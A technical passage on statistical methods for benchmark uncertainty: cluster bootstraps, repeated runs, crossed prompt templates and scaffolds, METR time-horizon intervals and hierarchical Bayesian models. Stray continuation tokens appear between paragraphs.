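The first pair had the largest gap of the nine. It became unresolved because the gap came mostly from certain subjects, so a different set of subjects could have produced a much smaller one. Resolving the pair would take 13,621 questions, not many more than the benchmark's 12,032, if the extra questions came from new subjects of the same average size. More questions in the same 14 subjects would barely help. If we treat the subjects as equal in size, the gap is now about 2.6 standard errors, and unlimited questions in those subjects would raise it to only about 2.7.

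The study's design effects use the average subject size. Allowing for the unequal sizes would raise the first pair's design effect to about 35 and the number of questions needed to about 15,100. This correction is much smaller than the one for SWE-bench Verified because MMLU-Pro's subjects are much closer in size.

The study resampled the 14 subjects 1,000 times and recalculated the correlations to see how much the result depended on these particular subjects. There were five unresolved pairs in 45% of the resamples and six in the other 55%. The first pair in the table was unresolved in only 55% of the resamples. Leaving out one subject at a time gave five unresolved pairs when the missing subject was health, law or psychology, and six otherwise.

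The choice of clusters mattered more. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping the questions into four difficulty levels left all nine unresolved. The difficulty result is less informative, because the study defined the levels by how well the same ten models did, and a new edition of the benchmark would not draw its difficulty levels at random.

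## How should repeated runs and prompt variants be resampled?

When each cluster is a single question run several times, a benchmark usually has hundreds of clusters, so the cluster bootstrap and the clustered standard error both work well. Difficulties arise when some questions have more runs than others, or when evaluators apply the same few prompt templates to every question, as they often do. Scores are then grouped by template as well as by question.

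### Repeated runs of the same question

Suppose an AI model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and the evaluator runs each of D questions R times. If σ_u² is the variance of the p_i and σ_e² is the average variance between runs of one question, the score has variance

Var(ȳ) = (σ_u² + σ_e²/R) / D

More runs shrink only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the p_i are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so σ_u² is 1/12 and σ_e² is 1/6. The table applies these values to 100 questions. The third column gives the standard error that results from treating every run as an independent score.

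| Runs per question | Correct standard error | Standard error from pooling all runs | Coverage of the pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with a single run, running every question twice reduces the variance by a third and running it six times reduces it by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The pooled standard error keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds runs, so the coverage of its confidence intervals gets worse.

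A bootstrap that redraws questions and keeps all their runs avoids this. If every question has the same number of runs, averaging each question's runs first and applying the ordinary bootstrap to those averages gives identical results. The two-stage bootstrap also redraws runs within each question, which would count the noise between runs twice.

The best number of runs per question depends on how much a new question costs. If writing a question costs c times as much as running it once, the variance for a given budget is lowest at R = √(c σ_e²/σ_u²). In Miller's case, c = 50 gives ten runs. If unused questions are available for free, running more questions once each is better.

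Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to remove the noise between runs, even though this takes less compute than extra runs. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it was right 60% of the time at the normal temperature, and always gets it wrong if it was right 40% of the time. In the example, σ_e² falls to zero but σ_u² rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance is then the same as with one run at the normal temperature, and extra runs no longer reduce it.

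### When some questions have more runs than others

Averaging all the runs together weights each question by its number of runs, n_i, which is usually unrelated to the question's importance. Averaging the runs within each question first, and then averaging those results, weights every question equally.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use that average in a version of the cluster bootstrap. They argue that a benchmark score is hard to interpret without an explicit theory of the capability behind it. In their simplest theory, a question has many possible phrasings, and the model's capability is its average accuracy over questions and phrasings. To estimate it, they score the model on several phrasings of each question. They then resample whole questions, keeping all the phrasings of each, and average the question averages in each resample. They take the percentile interval from these resampled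 scores.

Jo and Wilson describe the resulting intervals as robust to differences in the number of prompts per question. This is true if the evaluator fixes the numbers in advance. The expected average for question i is then p_i however many prompts it has, and the variance of the score is

Var(ȳ) = (σ_u² + σ_e² · (1/D) Σ 1/n_i) / D

The observed question averages vary because questions differ in difficulty and because runs of the same question differ, so the bootstrap includes both sources of variance. Uneven run counts reduce precision. If half of the questions have one run and half have 19, the average is ten runs per question, but the score is only as precise as with 1.9 runs of every question. In Miller's case with 100 questions, the standard error rises from 0.032 with ten runs of every question to 0.041 with the uneven counts, and the bootstrap interval widens accordingly.

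The claim fails if the number of prompts depends on the answers, as it can under another procedure in the same paper. Jo and Wilson suggest trying a few prompts per question, then dividing the rest of a fixed budget of prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's first scores. A question whose first three answers are all right gets no more prompts and keeps its perfect average. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any prompt, and every question whose first three answers disagree gets 12 more prompts. If the evaluator averages all the answers to each question, the expected score is about 88%. The bootstrap interval also centres on about 88%, and with enough questions it excludes the true score of 80%.

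For questions that the model usually gets wrong, the bias is in the opposite direction. Pooling all the answers isn't a good remedy, because questions of medium difficulty get most of the prompts. If the model answers half of the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, the pooled score under this allocation would be about 63% instead of 72.5%. It is safer to use the first answers only for planning and to score each question on at least one further prompt. Jo and Wilson's main experiments avoid the problem by using 20 phrasings of every question.

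Timeouts and crashes also make run counts unequal, and they are often more common on hard questions. Suppose a model would be correct 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the hard half, for a score of 60%, but half of its runs on the hard questions time out. If the lost runs are a random half, the pooled score is 70%, while the average of question averages is still 60%. If all the lost runs would have been wrong, the pooled score is 80% and the average of question averages is 75%.

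No resampling method can detect bias from lost runs, because those runs are missing from every resample. Owen and Eckles note that, with missing data in general, many different biases are compatible with the same observations. A timeout that users would also experience should count as a wrong answer. If the testing equipment was at fault, the evaluator should repeat the run. If that is impossible, scoring the missing runs first as all wrong and then as all right gives the range of possible scores.

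### Nested and crossed prompt variants

If an evaluator writes five rewordings of each question, the variants are nested, because each rewording belongs to one question. If the evaluator writes five templates and applies each to all the questions, the design is crossed. A score then belongs to two groups at once:

y_it = μ + u_i + v_t + e_it

Here u_i is the effect of question i, and v_t is how much template t raises or lowers the score on every question. The rest, e_it, includes noise between runs and how well a template suits a particular question. With D questions and T templates, the variance of the score is

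Var(ȳ) = σ_u²/D + σ_v²/T + σ_e²/(DT)

Redrawing questions captures the first and third terms. It misses the second, because every resample contains the same T templates.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and five templates, with σ_u² = 0.15 and σ_e² = 0.05, so the question averages have a standard deviation of 0.4. Let the template effects have a standard deviation of 0.02. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

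| Questions | Standard error from redrawing questions | Correct standard error | Coverage when redrawing only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The templates add a standard error of 0.02/√5, or 0.9 points, which adding questions doesn't reduce. Standard errors combine as squares, so the total at 500 questions is 2.0 points, rather than the 2.7 that simple addition would give. If the evaluator had instead written 2,500 separate rewordings, five per question, with the same standard deviation, the rewordings would add only 0.04 points. Template variance also disappears if only these five templates matter, for example because a product uses exactly those five.

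Jo and Wilson's experiments fall between the two designs. Each task had about 150 instruction formats, and they drew 20 at random for every question. The same formats recur across questions, so redrawing questions misses their shared effect. That effect is small because there are so many formats. Even if the formats' effects had a standard deviation of 0.05, they would contribute a standard error of only 0.4 points, compared with two or three from the questions. Drawing a few formats per question from a large pool is much better than applying the same five to every question, and it takes no more runs.

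With only one template, the score includes all of σ_v², and the evaluator cannot estimate it. For seven small open models on eight tasks, Jo and Wilson found that scores on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 points, and the direction varied by model and task. For GPT-4.1 and its mini version on a film recommendation task, the differences were at most about eight points.

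### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme of the usual kind gets the variance right for a table with both row and column effects. The noise, e_it, causes the problem because it is counted more than once. To reproduce σ_u², the evaluator must redraw whole questions, but the question averages also contain noise, which adds about σ_e²/(DT) to the variance. To reproduce σ_v², the evaluator must redraw whole templates, whose averages contain the same noise, so it is added again. Redrawing both together also reshuffles the noise left in the individual cells of the table, which adds it a third time.

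Owen and Eckles accept this excess in exchange for a method that works with any number of crossed groupings:

1. Draw a random weight with mean one and variance one for every question.
2. Draw another such weight for every template.
3. Give each score the product of its question's weight and its template's weight. Repeated runs of the same question and template share one weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average, and repeat.

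In large, sparse data, the method overstates the variance by about twice the naive variance, which is the variance the score would have if all N observations were independent. The relative error is therefore about 2 divided by the design effect. In the worst case, when there are no question or template effects and only noise, the estimate is three times the true variance, or seven times with three crossed groupings. The ordinary bootstrap can be much less accurate. Owen and Eckles calculate that on Netflix's 100 million film ratings, it would understate the contribution of differences between films to the variance by a factor of about 56,200.

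These approximations require that no single question or template makes up much of the data. With five templates applied to every question, each template accounts for a fifth of the data. Redrawing five templates from five keeps only about four fifths of the variance between them, so the interval can be too narrow. In the example with 500 questions, redrawing both questions and templates gives a standard error of about 2.04 points, close to the correct 2.00. With 5,000 questions it gives 1.00 instead of the correct 1.06, and with unlimited questions it gives 0.80 instead of the correct 0.89. The choice of weights also matters more with few templates. With weights of 0 or 2, one in 32 reweightings would drop all five templates and leave no data.

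For a complete table, a simple formula has no bias:

estimated variance = s_q²/D + s_t²/T − s_e²/(DT)

Here s_q² is the variance of the question averages, s_t² is the variance of the template averages, and s_e² is the variance that remains after removing both effects. The first two terms each include the noise, so the formula subtracts it once to avoid counting it twice. But an estimate from five templates is imprecise. When template effects dominate, the critical value should be 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. With unlimited questions, the interval in the example would then typically extend 2.5 points on either side of the score.

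### Computer-use agents: scenarios, configurations and runs

In the Meta study *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) show why repeating the same run many times is not enough. They recorded a leading AI model's successful sequences of clicks and keystrokes and replayed them with a small script that never looked at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. More runs from the same starting state would only have measured more precisely how well an agent handles that state.

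Their own benchmark, DigiWorld, has 387 task scenarios in 15 simulated mobile apps. Each scenario has many configurations, which vary the task details, app data, visual theme and opening screen. The script's success rate there was 6.9%, and the model's was 45.7%. The benchmark score is the average of the 15 app averages. D'Oro and colleagues chose the apps deliberately, so they treat them as fixed and resample scenarios, configurations and runs within each app.

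They tested this approach on simulated data with eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. They set the standard deviation of success rates to 0.25 between scenarios and 0.05 between configurations, based on DigiWorld results. Nominal 95% intervals had 17% coverage when they resampled only runs, 56% when they also resampled configurations, and 95% when they resampled scenarios as well.

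D'Oro and colleagues conclude that every level is necessary, but scenarios contribute about 97% of the variance of the simulated score. Configurations contribute well under 1%, so they can't explain the rise from 17% to 56%. A better explanation is that the configurations form a crossed table of three features, and resampling each feature separately counts the noise between runs several times. Given the same variances, redrawing whole scenarios with all their configurations and runs would give coverage of about 93%, slightly below the nominal level because each app has only eight scenarios. The main comparison did not include this simpler method.

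The paper also recommends the Wilson interval for results on a single configuration. With three runs, most configurations had either no successes or no failures, which gives the normal interval zero width. In simulations, the normal interval's coverage was 25%, while the Wilson interval's was close to 95%.

### Agent leaderboards: tasks and scaffolds

On agent leaderboards, the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions, plays the same role as the template. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting different reasoning settings of one model as separate models) and 13 scaffolds. The data are only partly crossed, since most combinations are missing and 11 of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

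Hardy and colleagues fitted logistic mixed models instead of resampling, which is reasonable because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Redrawing two scaffolds from two would lose half of the variance between them. On the log-odds scale, differences between tasks made up about 33% of the variance, differences between benchmarks 26%, and unexplained variation 24%. Models accounted for only 3% and scaffolds for 2%. Most of the variation between tasks and benchmarks cancels when models are run under the same conditions, so these shares don't mean that rankings are mostly noise.

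The study measures the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing real differences with the errors that could change the order. On the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Some models do better with one scaffold than another, and the resulting error in model rankings shrinks only with more scaffolds, just as template variance shrinks only with more templates. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

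Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to decide whether they are ranking models or complete systems and, if ranking models, to test them with several scaffolds. For rankings across many kinds of tasks, they recommend using a few tasks from each of several benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, whereas the full set costs more than $47,000.

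The general advice is more reliable than these projections. With so few scaffolds, it is hard to estimate how much scaffolds change rankings. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the estimated agreement between rankings from different scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The pooled results also depend heavily on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models unusually well.

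### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should draw one set of questions for both models in each resample and recalculate the difference between their scores. If the questions share passages, the evaluator redraws whole passages, keeping both models' scores on every question. The variance of the difference is

Var(ȳ_A − ȳ_B) = Var(ȳ_A) + Var(ȳ_B) − 2 Cov(ȳ_A, ȳ_B)

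The covariance is positive if both models tend to score low on the same questions. For a plain average, Miller applies the clustered standard error to the differences between the two models' scores, which gives nearly the same result as the bootstrap.

Miller considers two models whose p_i are both uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no noise between runs. Miller says pairing reduces the variance by a third, but the paper's formula gives a half. Noise between runs makes this reduction smaller. The table shows the standard error of the difference for 100 questions.

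| Runs per question | Treating the two scores as unrelated | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Unlimited | 0.041 | 0.029 |

Pairing two models' scores by question removes the variance due to shared question difficulty but not the noise between runs, which is independent for the two models. With one run per question, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference by only 9%. Extra runs are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring one. They can cut the variance of the paired difference by up to 80%, compared with two thirds for a single model's score.

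The two models don't need the same number of runs, because the evaluator compares their average scores on each question. The third run of one model is unrelated to the third run of the other. If one model has no completed runs on a question, dropping that question for both models keeps the comparison paired, but it can favour the model that failed to finish.

When both models are run on the same templates, the template effects only partly cancel in the score difference. A template that raises both models' scores equally doesn't affect the difference. In the example with five templates, suppose each model's template effects have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the correlation between the models is 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the templates contribute 0.9 points to the standard error of the difference, as they did for a single score.

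Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores the pairing. D'Oro and colleagues conclude from overlapping intervals that the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld is not statistically meaningful. But both models attempted the same scenarios, so a paired bootstrap could still find a difference. If two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, their separate 95% intervals overlap until the gap between the scores is twice the gap at which a paired 95% interval excludes zero.

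## What have hierarchical intervals shown on real evaluations?

The best-known hierarchical bootstrap intervals are probably those on the time-horizon plot from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert takes to complete the task. METR's tasks come in families and agents attempt each task several times, so the scores are grouped at two levels, by task and by family. A time horizon also depends much more than an average score does on which tasks are sampled.

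### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The tasks take humans between one second and 30 hours. METR (2026) released the next version in January, with 228 tasks in 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Agents usually attempt each task six to eight times.

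METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β (log h − log t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

In the fit, each task has a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. It would count 20 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the two families would count equally if all families had equal weight. For an average over the running example's ten clusters, square-root weights would raise the effective number of clusters from 4.2 to 7.2.

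*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats the square-root weights as a compromise between weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally. The choice matters little here, since Alexander Barry found in a March 2026 analysis for METR that dropping the weights changed time horizons by less than 10%.

The bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement.
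2. Draw tasks with replacement from each drawn family.
3. Draw attempts with replacement from each drawn task.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record h.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples. When a family is drawn more than once, each copy needs its own label, as in other cluster bootstraps that refit a model. If two copies shared a label, their combined weight would be √2 times the weight of one copy instead of twice, and the part of the standard error that comes from differences between families would be about 18% too small.

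The second step counts some task-level noise twice, as in any two-stage bootstrap. For an unweighted average over 228 tasks in 79 families, it would count about two thirds of the task-level noise twice. The third step adds less, because repeated attempts usually agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. METR reports that even among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

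### Why the upper limits are so high

For the strongest agents, the curve is so shallow that a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that β, success near the 50% point falls by only ten percentage points each time the task length doubles, so measuring the success rate ten points too high about doubles the estimated horizon.

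METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If these tasks were independent and the agent always passed half of them and always failed the rest, its success rate would have a standard error of about nine points. A 95% interval for the horizon would then extend by a factor of about 3.3 in each direction. This rough estimate is close to the actual interval of 5.3 to 66 hours reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

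The real interval extends much further upwards than downwards because the horizon depends on the reciprocal of the slope. With the 80% horizon fixed at 70 minutes, making the curve a third steeper would lower the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 6.7, while making it a third shallower would raise the horizon to 38 hours. Resamples that leave out long tasks the agent failed give shallow curves like this. The interval's upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

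The table shows estimates from the old and new suites, in minutes, with 95% intervals. In March 2026, a later correction to the fitting method lowered the horizons of recent agents by up to 20%.

| Agent | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
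| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The new suite has 31 long tasks instead of 14, and the upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

Most of the new estimates are inside the old intervals, but this is weak evidence that the intervals are accurate, because they allow for an entirely new set of tasks and 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks were already in the old suite, some in revised form. Even so, the new estimate for GPT-4 1106 is just outside its old interval. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different quantities, and the old intervals were not designed to cover that difference.

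*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major update in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks address the main cause of the wide intervals, but it is harder to measure how long humans take to complete them.

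### How much do modelling choices matter?

Barry's analysis for METR also tested how much other modelling choices affect the time horizon. The bootstrap intervals leave out the uncertainty from these choices because every resample uses the same type of curve and the same human times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent agents |
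| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping human times at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent agents |
| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% lower for the strongest agents, though anything from 0 to 60% is plausible |

Barry concluded that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis, since reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates inside the intervals. This holds when the changes are made one at a time, but most of them lower the estimate, and together they lower it further. When Barry left out the public tasks and also corrected for noise, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was between 5.2 and 5.6 hours with four different curves, close to the published interval's lower bound of 5.3 hours. Barry stresses that the noise correction is very uncertain, but the published interval could well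 be centred too high.

In one of Barry's experiments, changing every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how task difficulty changes with human time, whereas METR's model assumes a steady increase. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI agents as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Their second model also has random effects for families and individual tasks, and a beta-binomial term for the correlation between attempts. Both of their models predicted results on held-out families better than a version of METR's model on all 12 measures, although for most individual agents the improvement was too uncertain to confirm.

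For some agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. This happened because METR's bootstrap measures uncertainty about where the best-fitting logistic curve crosses 50%. If the true curve has a flat stretch, the agent's real success rate may cross 50% at a different task length. More resamples or more tasks of the same kind would not correct this.

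### The dispute over METR's intervals

Critics have objected that the data are too sparse for the conclusions people draw from them. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong user shash42 warned against large inferences from just 14 tasks. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because failing every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve. Cotra, who works at METR, also writes that the suite can hardly distinguish between the strongest agents now that they solve most of it.

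METR largely accepts this criticism. In a January 2026 METR post, Thomas Kwa admitted having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Kwa also saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

All agents attempt largely the same tasks, so overlapping intervals make the agents look harder to separate than they are. Kwa notes that the error in a comparison is a bit smaller than the error in a single horizon. If two horizons have equal standard errors on a log scale, this implies that their errors have a correlation somewhat above 0.5. METR resamples separately for each agent, so a paired comparison would require fitting both agents' curves to the same resampled tasks.

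METR also defends the long-run trend mainly on the grounds that agents share errors. A sample of unusually hard tasks lowers every agent's horizon, which moves the trend line down without changing its slope much. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The wide range of horizons also helps. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was 110 minutes, a difference of nearly 12 doublings. If both horizons were wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the number of doublings would change by only about 17%.

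The defence is weaker for short periods. With the new suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of older agents went down and those of newer ones went up. Errors in the horizon estimates are not fully shared between agents of very different ability, since GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours.

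A further objection is that METR treats human times as exactly known. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times, and the rest have estimates. By Barry's calculation, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in a reanalysis. The intervals widened by 14%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

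Correcting the human times could raise or lower horizons. METR averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Kwa had defended leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Barry's correction for noise lowers horizons, because the longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates.

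Neither correction removes an error that grows with task length, and such an error could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the related concern that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

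### The HiBayES comparison

Another way to handle several levels of grouping is to model them directly. HiBayES, software that UK AISI introduced for this purpose, fits Bayesian versions of models like the logistic mixed model described earlier. A typical model might be

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + effect of the AI model + effect of reasoning + u_domain + u_question

The last two terms are random effects for the subject area and the individual question. The model estimates all of these effects together, so its estimate for an area with little data also uses data from the other areas.

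*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares hierarchical models with naive intervals, a bootstrap over single items, and the cluster bootstrap. It tests the methods on question-answering benchmarks and on an agent benchmark, where it also reduces the amount of data.

The two methods that ignore grouping gave biased performance estimates, which could make differences between models look significant when they are not. The cluster bootstrap's point estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian method gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The paper therefore recommends hierarchical Bayesian models.

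Buran and Čadek's results also support modelling the extra variation. Standard approaches substantially underestimated uncertainty on their two benchmarks, although the ranking of agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.995). Greater stability with little data is a separate advantage, and it does not always mean greater accuracy.

### Bias, shrinkage or a different quantity?

A bootstrap normally supplies only the interval around a point estimate. A cluster bootstrap and an item bootstrap that start from the same average therefore have the same point estimate, and ignoring clusters does not bias it. When methods give different point estimates, they are usually calculating different statistics, such as a question-weighted mean and a cluster-weighted mean.

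Unbiased estimates can also change with the amount of data. Suppose a benchmark has 40 equal clusters whose averages have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an evaluator keeps ten of them at random. The average of those ten will typically differ from the full average by about 5.5 percentage points. The cluster bootstrap is still reliable if its interval widens enough to allow for this difference.

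Bayesian estimates move less because shrinkage pulls them towards a prior or a group average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares the bootstrap with a beta-binomial model and finds that prior information reduces the extra variability from a task with few questions. Suppose the prior is worth ten questions answered with 70% accuracy. On a two-question task, an AI model that gets both questions right would have an estimated accuracy of 75% instead of its raw score of 100%, and one that gets both wrong would have 58% instead of 0%. The same prior would have little influence on a task with 100 questions.

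Shrinkage dampens noise and real differences equally. If it alone explained the factor of four, the Bayesian estimate would keep only a quarter of any true difference between the effect of reasoning and its prior mean. That estimate would still be more accurate on average if the true effect were within about 1.3 standard errors of the prior mean. Beyond that, the unshrunken estimate would be more accurate on average, though less stable.

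A change of estimand could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the full benchmark has equal numbers of each, so its score is 70%. If three quarters of the tasks in a smaller sample are easy, the question-weighted mean rises to 80%. A Bayesian model with a term for difficulty can keep its estimate at 70% by weighting easy and hard tasks equally. This advantage comes from adjusting for the mix of tasks, which an evaluator could do without a Bayesian model by resampling clusters within each difficulty level and giving the levels fixed weights. An effect of reasoning in log-odds is also a different estimand from an effect in percentage points.

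The reported factor of four could come from any combination of these causes. To separate them, an evaluator could use every method to estimate the same quantity, such as the difference in percentage points on a fixed mix of tasks, and repeat the analysis on many random subsets of the benchmark. If a method's estimates average to the full-data value, the variation between subsets is noise. If the Bayesian estimates are consistently closer to the prior in small subsets, at least part of their stability comes from shrinkage.

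## How can an evaluator choose an interval and test its coverage?

The right interval depends on the benchmark's cluster sizes and on what the score is meant to estimate. Published simulations help narrow the choice of method, but few resemble any particular benchmark, so an evaluator can run a short simulation with the benchmark's own cluster sizes.

### Before choosing a method

The procedure needs only a table with a score and a cluster label for every question.

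1. Name the estimand. Decide between the question-weighted and the cluster-weighted mean, and between describing only these clusters and generalising to new ones.
2. Define the clusters. When generalising, these are the units that a new edition of the benchmark would replace as a whole, such as passages or templates.
3. List the cluster sizes.
4. Compute the effective number of clusters, N²/Σn_i², and the largest cluster's share of the questions.
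5. Check whether size and score are related. Plot the cluster averages against size, and use the cluster bootstrap to get an interval for the difference between the question-weighted and cluster-weighted means.
6. Recompute the score leaving out one cluster at a time.
7. Choose a method from the table in the next subsection.

Defining the clusters is hardest when groups are nested. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, clustering by paragraph misses any correlation between paragraphs of the same article, while clustering by article leaves only 35 clusters. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) describes a test for such cases that compares the variance estimates from the larger and smaller groups. In data on pupils from four grades in each of 17 Delhi schools, the test gave a p-value of 0.014, or 0.067 in its bootstrap version. MacKinnon took this as moderately strong evidence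 for clustering by school, even though that left 17 clusters instead of 68. The test is a diagnostic, not an automatic rule, and for a benchmark, how its makers collected the questions matters more than the test result.

An effective number of clusters close to the actual number is reassuring. The two are close for MMLU-Pro, but the effective number is much lower than the actual number for SWE-bench Verified. Economists have sometimes cited 42 clusters as enough, which MacKinnon calls a severe oversimplification. MacKinnon says even 50 clusters would be a challenge if their effective number were only 11.

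With few clusters, the interval for the difference between the two means will be wide, so it can include zero even if cluster size and score are related. A method that does not assume they are unrelated is then safer.

If leaving out one cluster changes the score much more than leaving out any other, the interval depends heavily on that cluster. A single average may also describe the benchmark poorly, in which case the evaluator should report that cluster's score separately.

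### Choosing by situation

| Situation | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Many clusters, none dominant | Clustered standard error, or the cluster bootstrap for statistics other than an average | Tiny clusters add little to the effective number |
| Few clusters of similar size | Clustered standard error with the D/(D − 1) correction and a t value with D − 1 degrees of freedom | Percentile cluster bootstrap intervals are too narrow |
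| One or two dominant clusters | Bell–McCaffrey variance and degrees of freedom | The interval may be too wide to separate models |
| Score near 0 or 1 | Wilson interval with the effective sample size and t correction | A perfect score says nothing about the design effect |
| The same few templates for every question | Variance formula for questions and templates together | A few templates give an imprecise estimate of template variance |
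| Interest in the variance components | PREB for continuous scores, or a parametric bootstrap of a logistic mixed model for right-or-wrong answers | Both assume that cluster effects are unrelated to size |

The variance formula for crossed templates and questions can give a smaller standard error than the formula for questions alone. MacKinnon attributes such results to sampling error. Two research teams have independently proposed calculating the standard error for templates, for questions, and for both together, and using the largest.

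Several rows can apply at once. For the AI model that scores 0.40 on the running example's largest cluster and 0.80 on the others, the Bell–McCaffrey interval runs from 0.24 to 1.04, so its upper limit is above a perfect score. Putting the same variance and critical value into the Wilson formula gives an interval from 0.27 to 0.89. This combination is a reasonable candidate, but an evaluator should test it by simulation before relying on it.

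### A simulation with the benchmark's own clusters

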